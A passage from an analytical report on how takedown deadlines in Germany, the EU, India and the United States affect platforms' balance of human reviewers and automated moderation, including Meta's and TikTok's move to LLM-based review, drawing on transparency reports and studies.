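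The reports are therefore evidence against the claim that a deadline causes automation, at least for the complaints it covers. They reveal much less about indirect effects, because a company could respond to the Act by using software to remove more posts before anyone complained, and those removals wouldn't appear in the statutory figures. Mchangama notes that after the Act's adoption Facebook broadened its definition of hate speech and deleted far more content. YouTube began using machine learning to flag violent extremism in June 2017, the month the German parliament passed the Act. Both companies also faced pressure from other governments, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the Act caused these changes.

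At least some of the reviewers came from other takedown work. Facebook chose people who had performed well on other takedown requests for at least three to six months, and they continued to work in other queues. This resembles the shift of good reviewers to urgent work described in the previous section. The reports don't show whether software took over any of the work these people left behind.

### Did the companies remove too much?

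Platforms rejected more than 80% of complaints in 2022 and 2023, although critics had predicted that they would comply with most of them to avoid fines. The high rejection rate is strong evidence against wholesale over-removal of reported posts. Heldt also saw no sign of it in the first reports.

A low removal rate doesn't show that the companies removed the right posts, though. Suppose 15 of 100 complaints are justified and a company removes 15 posts. Its removal rate is 15% whether those posts were all unlawful or all lawful. Google says most complaints under the Act were unsubstantiated, and many complaints about insults came from third parties rather than the person insulted. If so, even a company that removed every doubtful post would have a low removal rate. The figures also leave out people who stopped posting. Tworek and Leerssen mention senior politicians from the liberal FDP who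 said they held back because of the Act.

Checking whether decisions were correct requires reading the posts. Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues did this in *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, which studied an anonymous, medium-sized German forum with about 720,000 posts a month. They drew two random samples of 800 posts from January to April 2019, one from all posts and the other from posts that moderators had deleted. Two advanced law students classified each post without knowing what the forum had decided, and three senior colleagues helped them settle their disagreements.

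The forum's moderators had deleted 29 of the 800 posts in the second sample for legal reasons. The researchers agreed that three of these were unlawful. Another five arguably broke the forum's terms, but the researchers found no reason to delete the remaining 21, which included advice on buying a computer. They also considered 28 other posts unlawful that the moderators had deleted for different reasons. In the sample of all posts, they judged seven unlawful, and five of those were still online.

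Agreement on three posts out of 29 is poor, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 2% to 27%. The students' 97% agreement rate for the sample of all posts is also less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all posts were lawful. Two people who each marked a random 1% of posts as unlawful would agree about 98% of the time. Even when the researchers agreed that a post was unlawful, they mostly disagreed about which law it broke.

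The study can't show that the deadline caused the errors, because it has no comparison from before 2018 and it isn't clear that the 24-hour rule applied to this forum. It does suggest that human moderators can misread the law badly in both directions, so keeping people in charge of complaints doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. Larger platforms with specialist legal teams may have done better, but their reports don't include an independent check of this kind.

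### How long does a legal judgement take?

Critics often compare the deadline with the time courts need. The German average for hate speech cases is 679 days, nearly 100 times the Act's longer limit of seven days. Mchangama gives averages of 421 days for France, 601 for Denmark and 35 for the United Kingdom, where the figure is much lower because the count starts at the first court hearing.

Because the court figures also include time spent on procedure, the law students' working times are a better guide to how long the judgement takes. The students took between five seconds and 53 minutes per post, including posts where they had to read the surrounding conversation. A reviewer could finish even the slowest of these within 24 hours if the company had enough reviewers to start on time. But reviewers may not get 53 minutes. Wagner and colleagues cite press reports that moderators at one Facebook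 contractor had about 30 seconds per decision, although those moderators weren't part of the German legal teams.

Facebook consulted outside lawyers less often over time, which may reflect a change in how it handled difficult cases. It consulted them on 54 of 886 complaints in the first half of 2018, 11 of 77,671 in the first half of 2021 and three of 125,195 in the second half of 2022. By then its staff may have had enough guidance from earlier cases to manage without help, or they may have been deciding doubtful cases with less advice than before.

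## What happens when the limit is one, three or 48 hours?

Germany's rule gave platforms at least a day and left the legal judgement to them. The EU's one-hour limit for terrorist content and India's three-hour limit start only after an authority or court has judged the material. No official checks a request before the American 48-hour limit starts. Platforms must therefore exercise the most judgement under the 48-hour limit, the longest of the three, so the number of hours is a poor guide to how hard a deadline is to meet.

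The EU regulation has applied since 2022. By early December 2026, the Indian limit had been in force for less than ten months and the American one for less than seven, so most claims about their effects were still predictions.

### One hour to carry out an order

The EU regulation allows a platform to delay for only a few reasons, which don't include disagreement about whether the material is terrorist content. A platform that disagrees must first remove the material or block it throughout the EU, and can then challenge the order. The EU adopted this rule a year after France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar one-hour duty.

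According to FRA, member states have authorised police forces, intelligence services, prosecutors and media regulators to issue orders, and courts take part in only a few countries. In some states a second body reviews each order before it goes out.

FRA published its study of the regulation in January 2026, after the European Commission asked for research on how the law affects fundamental rights. Between July 2024 and January 2025, its staff interviewed 62 people from authorities, platforms, civil society and universities. The interviews averaged 90 minutes, and FRA promised the participants anonymity. The study covered only some member states, and FRA doesn't claim that its findings represent the whole EU or industry, so the interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

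An employee of one platform told FRA that the company always removes the material first and reviews it afterwards. Another said their company would remove it within minutes. A third, whose company hadn't yet received an order, expected to trust the authority's assessment. Staff at some large platforms try to assess the material within the hour, but they often run out of time. One said the company frequently needs to ask an authority to explain its order, especially when the material doesn't look like terrorist content. It usually has to remove the material before getting an answer.

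None of this requires a classifier. An employee who removes whatever an order names uses about as much judgement as a program would. The authority now makes the decision, and the platform's reviewers can no longer correct it before the content is removed.

Small companies have even less reason to question an order. An employee of one that had received orders told FRA that the risk of a fine discourages them from doing so. They also struggle to keep someone available at all hours, and one interviewee thought that start-ups with one or two people were very unlikely to manage any limit under 24 hours. The regulation requires an authority to send a platform information about the procedure at least 12 hours before its first order, although one official admitted skipping this step when a removal was urgent.

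### How many orders, and how good are they?

Platforms receive few removal orders. Member states issued just over 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, or about three a day across the EU, according to a Commission evaluation reported in *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (The Brussels Times, 2026). TikTok had received 191 by the end of 2024, more than X, Facebook and Instagram combined. A large platform could easily assign a human reviewer to each order.

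However, some of the civil society and academic experts told FRA that authorities may collect material and then send a batch of orders, which leaves the platform one hour to deal with all of them. The earlier example of 300 simultaneous orders was invented and much larger than anything these totals suggest, but a smaller batch would also leave reviewers less time for each order. Batching also raises doubts about the urgency, because if an authority can wait while it gathers more material, it is hard to see why the platform can't have longer to check it.

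Some officials told FRA they would accept removal within 24 hours, so they evidently agree that not every item is urgent. Others had seen delays of 15 minutes to a couple of days. The one-hour limit is therefore less rigid in practice than it looks, though a platform can't know in advance which authority will be lenient.

Officials told FRA that nearly 90% of orders end in removal. The Commission's evaluation gives 92%, using data up to April 2025. Both figures measure how often platforms comply, and they would be just as high if many of the orders were mistaken.

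*Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), published by WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, looks more closely at how an authority reaches its decisions. It draws on documents, 28 interviews and a comparison of the Dutch system with those of Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The Dutch authority, the ATKM, issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, around a fifth of the EU total. Platforms carried out almost all of them within an hour, and the ATKM imposed no fines.

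ATKM staff search for material by hand. Several of them usually assess each item and explicitly consider freedom of expression. The authority estimates that about three-quarters of the items it flags never lead to an order. Some are extremist but don't clearly meet the legal definition of terrorist content, while others have disappeared by the time an order is ready. A platform that received the same items as complaints would have to judge the doubtful ones itself.

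The evaluators found no sign of structural errors or systematic over-removal. But nobody had appealed against an ATKM order, so no court had checked how the authority interprets the definition. FRA found no court challenge anywhere in the EU to any decision under the regulation by the end of 2024, and the officials it interviewed knew of no order that another country's authority had overturned. One official responsible for checking foreign orders said, "I don't always open the file to see the content". Some officials take the absence of challenges as evidence that the orders are sound, but it may also mean that users don't know they can object, or that the platform never told them why their post disappeared.

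The ATKM's careful assessment takes time. Its staff must also ask the police whether a removal would disrupt an investigation, and the material stays online meanwhile. The one-hour limit excludes all of this time, so a platform can meet it for a video that the authority found much earlier.

WODC recommends that the ATKM acquire automated detection tools, partly so that it can find material outside office hours. People could still assess what the tools found. But if the tools found much more material and staffing stayed the same, the ATKM would face the same queueing problem as the platforms.

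Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that the regulation reduces terrorism. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026) that the European Commission's evaluation found the rules effective in curbing terrorism and extremism online. WODC is more cautious. It thinks it plausible that orders make some terrorist material less visible, but notes that nobody measured how much was online before the law took effect, and that material often moves to other platforms or to encrypted services. Before the evaluation, the Commission had said it would consider revising the regulation in light of the results.

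### Requests that are hard to refuse

Authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026, about 56 for every order, by the Commission's count. Platforms are, in principle, free to refuse referrals.

The power to issue orders seems to have made referrals harder to refuse. Several officials told FRA that platforms had become more responsive since the regulation took effect, and that the threat of an order backed by a fine was a strong incentive. One official described this as the aim of the law. FRA notes that platforms' greater awareness of terrorist content could also explain part of the change.

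A platform that obeys a referral may be relying on a less careful assessment than it thinks. An authority that issues an order has to explain why the material is terrorist content, and in some countries it needs another body's approval. Referrals take less work, which is one reason officials like them. Some interviewees said that platforms without terrorism specialists may assume the authority has done its checks and remove the material without reviewing it themselves.

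The regulation's protections don't cover referrals either. The uploader can't ask for the cross-border check that applies to orders and has to rely on the platform's ordinary complaints process. Authorities must publish basic figures on their orders but don't have to report referrals, so referrals are harder to study even though there are more of them.

Half of the platform employees FRA interviewed still preferred referrals, which they found familiar and less formal. Others warned that the one-hour deadline for orders makes over-removal more likely. Some officials and civil society experts believed platforms preferred orders for their legal clarity. The Netherlands is one of the few member states that use only orders, and WODC suggests it consider adding referrals, partly because they would give platforms more time to respond. The extra time would help platforms that want to make their own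 judgement, but it would do little for users of platforms that remove everything an authority flags.

### From repeated orders to automated detection

Orders can also lead to automation through a separate part of the regulation. An authority can declare a platform "exposed to terrorist content", for example after it receives two or more orders within 12 months. The platform must then adopt "specific measures" to keep such material off its service. Authorities have differed widely in when they use this power.

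| Platform | Authority that made the decision | Year | Orders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundCloud | Germany | 2023 | 2 |
| Instagram | Ireland | 2024 | 23 by the end of the year |
| Facebook | Ireland | 2024 | 33 by the end of the year |
| X | Ireland | 2024 | 43 by the end of the year |
| TikTok | Ireland | 2024 | 191 by the end of the year |

The platform chooses the measures. The authority can reject them as inadequate and ask for more, but it can't insist on a particular tool. Germany's regulator commissioned Goldmedia's *Status quo of specific measures of hosting services for content moderation* (2023) to find out what it could reasonably expect. Goldmedia interviewed eight hosting companies and six firms that sell moderation services, to derive minimum standards for companies of different sizes. Its examples of specific measures include adequate staffing, technical tools and better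 ways for users to report material. A platform could therefore comply by hiring people, and if it buys software instead, the regulation requires human oversight.

Interviewees from every group FRA spoke to nevertheless expected strong pressure to automate. A platform has to show that it is tackling terrorist material more effectively, and software can search far more posts than a team of moderators. Some civil society experts added that platforms face legal risk for removing too little but not for removing too much. Several officials disagreed, arguing that platforms have commercial reasons to avoid over-removal. Most authorities and platforms had no practical experience with specific measures when FRA interviewed them, so these views were predictions.

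The evidence is somewhat better for an indirect effect that began earlier. Civil society experts, including some who had worked in moderation, recalled that the major platforms stepped up their efforts when the Commission proposed the regulation in 2018, apparently hoping to avoid it. If they are right, the prospect of a law changed moderation years before any one-hour limit applied. FRA also found a widespread shift towards automated detection and less human review, but it attributes this only partly to regulation, and interviewees also mentioned cost-cutting and lay-offs. The study has no comparison that would separate these causes.

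One interviewee said that during high-risk events such as protests, a platform may remove everything its software flags as potentially problematic, and reviewers may then take up to 24 hours to look at it. The platform chooses to do this even though no removal order has set a deadline, which suggests that fear of hosting the wrong material can have the same effect as a deadline.

Material flagged by an authority gets better treatment because companies send it straight to specialist staff. Ordinary moderators handle what the software finds, which is most of the suspected terrorist material. The law may therefore increase automation mainly where its deadline doesn't apply, as the earlier discussion of moving reviewers between queues suggested.

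### Which material attracts orders?

About 84% of the orders sent through Europol's system up to March 2025 targeted jihadist material, and about 13% targeted right-wing material. Jihadists carried out 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, including the deadliest. Nobody knows how much terrorist material of each kind is online, so these figures aren't proof that the authorities are biased.

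The interviews suggest that authorities find right-wing material harder to act on. More than half of the officials said that material other than jihadist propaganda is typically harder to assess. Right-wing extremists often use memes and jargon that stay close to the limits of the law. Authorities also rely on official lists of terrorist organisations, which contain few right-wing groups. Some officials even believed that the regulation covered only jihadist material, although it makes no such distinction. All this makes false negatives more likely for right-wing material.

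For Arabic, the greater concern is false positives. Words can have different meanings in different dialects, and officials said translation tools were of limited use. Several interviewees reported that orders increased after the attacks of 7 October 2023 and mostly targeted pro-Palestinian material. FRA concludes that Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of wrongful removal, but it bases this on interviews and earlier research because it had no sample of orders to check for mistakes.

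A second check would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. But platforms use the same lists of organisations as the authorities, and their classifiers also have trouble with Arabic dialects. A platform that reviewed every order might therefore repeat some of the authority's errors, even if it had more than an hour.

### Three hours in India

India's three-hour limit took effect on 20 February 2026, replacing a 36-hour limit that gave platforms time to question a doubtful order. On a weekday, a company could leave an order that arrived at night for its lawyers to read in the morning. Now it will probably comply unless someone qualified to object is on duty at night. FRA's interviews with large platforms support this, although three hours allows more time for an answer than one.

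India also shortened the limits for some user complaints. The platform has to judge the material in these complaints itself, so a shorter limit leaves it less time for review.

The biggest difference between the Indian and EU rules is that India requires large platforms to use automated tools, including to block identical copies, whereas the EU regulation lets platforms choose their tools. If an order is wrong, each lawful copy that the software blocks is another false positive. Even when the order is right, hash matching may block a news report that shows the same video.

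These requirements make the effect of the three-hour limit hard to measure. Automated removals could rise sharply after February 2026 because the law now demands them. A better test would compare how often platforms questioned or refused orders before and after the change. If refusals fell while the orders stayed similar, the shorter limit probably led platforms to use their own judgement less, whether or not they relied on software.

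The opposition party's lawsuit over Meta's automated takedowns may clarify what the law allows. It can't provide an error rate, because people sue over removals they consider wrong, and lawful posts removed without a challenge don't reach a court.

### 48 hours in the United States

Reviewers handling requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act can rarely tell from an image whether the person in it consented to its publication. Software can check that a request is complete, but it can't determine consent either.

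A 48-hour limit is fairly generous. In the invented surge of 1,500 notices, eleven reviewers could reach every notice under a 12-hour limit, and the large platforms in Germany had enough staff to review complaints within 24 hours. The deadline alone gives a company of that size little reason to replace reviewers with software.

The penalties, which can reach $53,088 per violation, could have a larger effect. Suppose a platform believes that wrongly leaving an image up carries a 1% chance of the maximum penalty, an expected loss of about $531. Suppose also that removing a lawful image costs it $5. The threshold formula then gives 5 / (5 + 531), or about 0.9%. The platform would save money by removing the image even if it were 99% sure that the request was unfounded. If removing a lawful image cost it $50, the threshold would still be only about 9%.

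These amounts are invented, except for the maximum penalty. If the platform stands to lose $5, a human review that costs more than that isn't worth paying for, so the platform would have reason to accept requests automatically even if Congress had allowed a week.

Platforms must also look for known identical copies, a task that suits software. Victims shouldn't have to find and report every copy of the same image, and hash matching can spare them much of that work. But if a platform accepts an unfounded request, the matching may also remove lawful copies that nobody reported.

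The prediction that the Act will cause over-removal comes from incentives like these. Latham & Watkins's advice to remove images unless they are clearly lawful shows how one law firm interprets those incentives, but it doesn't show what platforms have done. A useful first measure would be the share of valid-looking requests that platforms refuse. In Germany, platforms refused more than 80% of complaints in 2022 and 2023. A refusal rate close to zero under the American law would suggest that platforms were deferring to requesters. It wouldn't prove over-removal, because people who report intimate images of themselves are probably right far more often than strangers who report an insult.

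## What happened when platforms changed the balance of reviewers and software?

No government has tested a takedown deadline by applying it to randomly chosen platforms. But some platforms have abruptly lost reviewers, changed their software's thresholds or replaced people with software. Although deadlines didn't cause these changes, the changes show what companies do with material that nobody has time to review.

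### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to decide about them. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the company sent its reviewers home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, it let software remove videos without review, knowing that some broke no rule. It accepted this lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online.

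The figures below come from YouTube, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
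| Videos removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |

Tubefilter gives 6.1 million removals for the first quarter, but YouTube says that removals more than doubled in the second, which fits only the lower figure. The doubling also depends on the baseline. Neowin (2020) reports that YouTube removed about 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, so the total for the same quarter of 2020 was only 27% higher.

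The appeals are better evidence that accuracy fell. Uploaders appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. Appeals don't measure the total number of wrong removals, because most uploaders never appeal. Removals of material that YouTube's software flagged as possible extremism or child endangerment more than tripled, and the company acknowledges that it removed a larger number of harmless videos in these areas, including dares and challenges.

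YouTube also tried to reduce the harm its mistakes did to uploaders. When it removes a video for breaking the rules, it normally gives the channel a "strike", a penalty that can eventually lead to termination. During this period it withheld strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. Tubefilter reports that YouTube terminated about two million channels in each quarter, even though video removals doubled. The company also assigned extra staff to appeals, which in effect moved some human review from before removal to after it, but only for uploaders who appealed. Uploaders who received no strike had less reason to appeal, so some wrongful removals may have gone unchallenged.

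By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines couldn't be as precise as people, according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube now says its software sends most suspected violations to a reviewer before the company acts.

### Facebook and Instagram in the same months

Facebook sent its reviewers home in the same month. Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) explains that the company relied heavily on people to review material about suicide and self-injury and material that sexually exploits children. With fewer reviewers, it acted on much less of some of this material. The figures in the table come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

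| Items acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | −52% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |

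Tubefilter's summary that removals of child sexual abuse material fell by almost half is therefore true only of Instagram. The drop in suicide-related removals on Facebook is also weaker evidence than it looks. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that these removals had already fallen from 5 million in late 2019, and most of that earlier drop came before the reviewers left.

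The Instagram figures are more convincing because they returned to their pre-pandemic levels after many reviewers were back at work. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) records 1.3 million items for suicide and self-injury and 1.0 million for child exploitation in the third quarter.

These falls don't measure how much extra harm users saw. Rosen says the remaining reviewers concentrated on the worst material, so the falls would overstate the harm. But reviewers also help improve the software that finds copies, so an item that no reviewer saw may have left many copies online.

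According to Rosen, hate speech removals rose because Facebook had improved and expanded its automation in several languages. It isn't clear how many of the extra removals were correct. Facebook often couldn't offer appeals that quarter, so its users had fewer chances than YouTube's to expose mistakes.

The same shortage of reviewers therefore led to opposite errors. YouTube often removed flagged videos when it had no one to review them, so false positives rose. Instagram apparently left up much of the material that needed a reviewer, so false negatives rose. A plausible explanation is that a company can fall back on removal only if its software can identify what to remove. Software may be able to identify copies of known images but struggle to tell a post encouraging self-injury from one about recovery. Facebook is unlikely to have simply cared less about missed violations, since few are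 worse than child exploitation.

### Meta turns its software down

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, cut back its automated removals, though no shortage of reviewers had prompted the change. Its software had looked for every kind of violation, but would now focus on illegal and severe ones. Meta would usually wait for a user's report before acting on the rest. It also required more confidence before removing anything. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged the trade-off, saying "we’re going to catch less bad stuff".

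Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company switched off the systems that made too many mistakes, raised thresholds and sometimes added layers of review. Mistakes in the United States halved within a quarter. By the second quarter they were down more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

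The number of mistakes can fall because a company removes less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in the first quarter, and hateful content removals fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. It adds that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the reduction in mistakes.

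Precision is more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that it was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram that quarter, while the December 2024 estimate implies 80% to 90%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that removals became somewhat more accurate on average and that much of the fall in mistakes came from removing less. Even so, Meta counted about 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

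Meta tracks what it misses by estimating prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. In early 2025, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, and the clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. The last row of the table comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), and the row above it comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

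| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | Higher (no figure given) | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and workflows that changed how it labels samples |
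| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the new labelling may explain much of the increase. The first half of 2025 is better evidence of the trade-off, because Meta attributes the rises in both quarters at least partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, argues that the stable figures for other violations probably don't reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms, because the company at the same time changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech. A post that broke the old rules but not the new ones no longer counts towards prevalence, however many people see it.

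### Replacing reviewers with language models

Meta also began using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to help review content. In early 2025 the models took items that were very likely harmless out of the review queue, which gave reviewers more time for the rest. Meta went much further in March 2026, announcing that it would use LLM-based systems across its apps and rely less on outside contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch only where a system has consistently beaten the existing methods in every test. People would still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

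By June 2026 AI handled half of Meta's review tasks, and the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to a summary of a Financial Times report (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). Another summary of that report, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, applies the 90% target only to some types of content. It adds that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, though the company disputes that cost was the reason for the change.

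TikTok is making similar cuts. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes the company's move to "AI-first moderation". *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that redundancies at TikTok and Meta affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. The platforms are also moving some of the work elsewhere, so the number of jobs lost in Europe overstates the shift to software.

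Meta says its tests show that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. In one earlier test, a system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If these results hold in everyday use, replacing reviewers could reduce both missed violations and wrongful removals, which changing a threshold can't do.

Some results from everyday use are encouraging. Precision on Instagram rose to about 92% by mid-2026, and the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in six months, which Meta credits to LLMs. But Meta has also started using AI to measure prevalence, so an AI system might both miss a violation and leave it out of the count.

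Some Meta employees give a different account. In November 2026 they told the Guardian that the cuts had left "skeleton teams", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the AI often removes legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times as many per month, though some of the increase may be due to the group becoming better known.

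Both accounts could be true. Meta's figures are averages over huge numbers of removals, and a system can do better on average while getting worse at political speech in Turkish. To settle the question, Meta would have to publish error rates by language and type of content.

A software error can also affect many more decisions than one reviewer's misreading of a rule. Meta reports that a single bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled its false positives. The Decoder reports that the new models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. If few reviewers remain, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train the models or check their output.

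### Losing reviewers and losing time

In the queueing example, losing half the reviewers reduces the number of human decisions as much as losing half the time. The events of 2020 are therefore useful evidence about deadlines, but a deadline differs from a staff shortage in several ways.

Most importantly, a deadline usually comes with a penalty for leaving material up, whereas in 2020 Facebook could leave unreviewed posts online without missing a new legal time limit. For the material it covers, a deadline should therefore lead to wrongful removals, as on YouTube, more often than missed violations, as on Instagram. A company might still miss violations elsewhere if it moves reviewers from other queues to meet the deadline.

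Companies can also prepare for a deadline. Legislators usually announce one months ahead, and the large platforms in Germany responded by assigning people to the complaints. The pandemic, by contrast, removed reviewers within days, and YouTube couldn't simply hire replacements. The 2020 figures may therefore overstate a deadline's effect on a company that can afford more staff, though they may be a fair guide to a sudden surge.

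YouTube's software first detected 95% of the videos that the company removed in spring 2020, and 42% of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. Most deadlines instead apply to material that a person or authority has reported, and automated removal should be more precise for that material than it was at YouTube.

Meta's new AI systems will make the effects of the newest deadlines harder to study. Meta announced the systems in March 2026, after India's three-hour limit took effect and before the American 48-hour limit did. If software's share of Meta's decisions rose in either country that year, it would probably have risen without the new deadline too. Researchers would need to compare India and the United States with countries where Meta introduced the same systems but no deadline changed.

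## How much is decided by software now, and how accurately?

The EU has the most detailed public evidence, because the DSA makes platforms report their moderation in two ways. When a platform restricts a user's content, it must submit its statement of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records whether software found the item and how much of the decision was automated, but doesn't include the item itself. Platforms also publish reports with totals, staff numbers and accuracy figures, and the largest platforms must do so twice a year.

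Companies used to choose their own format for these reports. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template whose categories match the database, and the European Commission lists the first reports in this format as published in February 2026. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the Commission said it expected the change to let researchers check the reports against the database. By May 2026, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci had made this comparison for eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), using 630 million database entries and the reports for the second half of 2025. The two sources often differ, even on who made the decisions.

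### Who made the decision?

TikTok marked 91% of its database entries as fully automated, and its own report gives a similar share for removals it initiated. Its use of automation has since increased slightly. According to Social Media Today (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

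X marked nearly all its entries as decided without any automation and on the same day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. It submitted only about 220,000 entries to the database, leaving out 20.9 million own-initiative actions counted in its report.

Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described the same contradiction, so the new template didn't resolve it. In its database entries, Pinterest lists 99% of the items as found by people and the decisions as only partly automated, but in its report it attributes a very high share of decisions to software alone.

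Companies may define partial and full automation differently. If a reviewer rejects one image and software then removes 5,000 copies, one company could call those removals partly automated and another fully automated. The Commission was still talking to platforms and national regulators about inconsistencies in December 2026, as it reports in *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

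The share of decisions counted as automated depends heavily on the definition. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone make up about 24% of the 630 million entries. If every decision by Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest were also counted as fully automated, the share would be about 89%.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three Meta employees (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), puts the automated share even higher, stating that automated systems decide "essentially every eligible item" unless the law requires human involvement. It gives no data for this. Meta had handed only half of its review tasks to AI by June 2026, though most of its decisions may never become review tasks.

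### How many decisions began with a notice?

Takedown deadlines mostly apply to notices and orders, and notices account for very little of the EU data. In Trujillo and colleagues' counts, about 2.3 million database entries, less than 0.5% of the total, followed a notice of illegal content from an ordinary user or organisation. This figure is unreliable because 1.8 million of those entries came from Snapchat, whose own report lists only 2,961.

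About 59,000 of TikTok's database entries followed such a notice. The 91% figure would be the same whether people decided all of them or none.

Some companies still have people review notices. Snapchat states that it handles every notice from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators recognise as experts in illegal content, without automated means. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, says much the same about the notices of illegal content it receives. Large platforms handled complaints in Germany in a similar way. However, Snapchat took only about 400 actions on trusted flaggers' notices in six months, so it could easily afford the staff.

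The database doesn't record when a notice arrived. Researchers can calculate the time from publication to removal, as Truong and colleagues did, but they can't tell whether a platform met a deadline or relied more on software as the deadline approached. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) also summarises earlier research which found that platforms often leave optional fields blank. The DSA sets no deadline in hours, so researchers can't use its data to compare similar notices with and without one.

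Meta says that a few countries outside the EU require it to restrict content automatically and at scale. Its restrictions under local laws worldwide fell from over 35 million in the first half of 2025 to more than 27 million in the second half, mainly because it made fewer automated blocks in Indonesia. These numbers are far larger than the EU's notice-based removals, but they result from a duty to automate, so they aren't evidence that a deadline would have had the same effect.

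### What companies report about accuracy

The EU template includes the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals. The table gives the companies' own figures, as Trujillo and colleagues compiled them. The last column is inferred, as explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | under 1% |
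| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | roughly 3–10% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | roughly 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | no possible value |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
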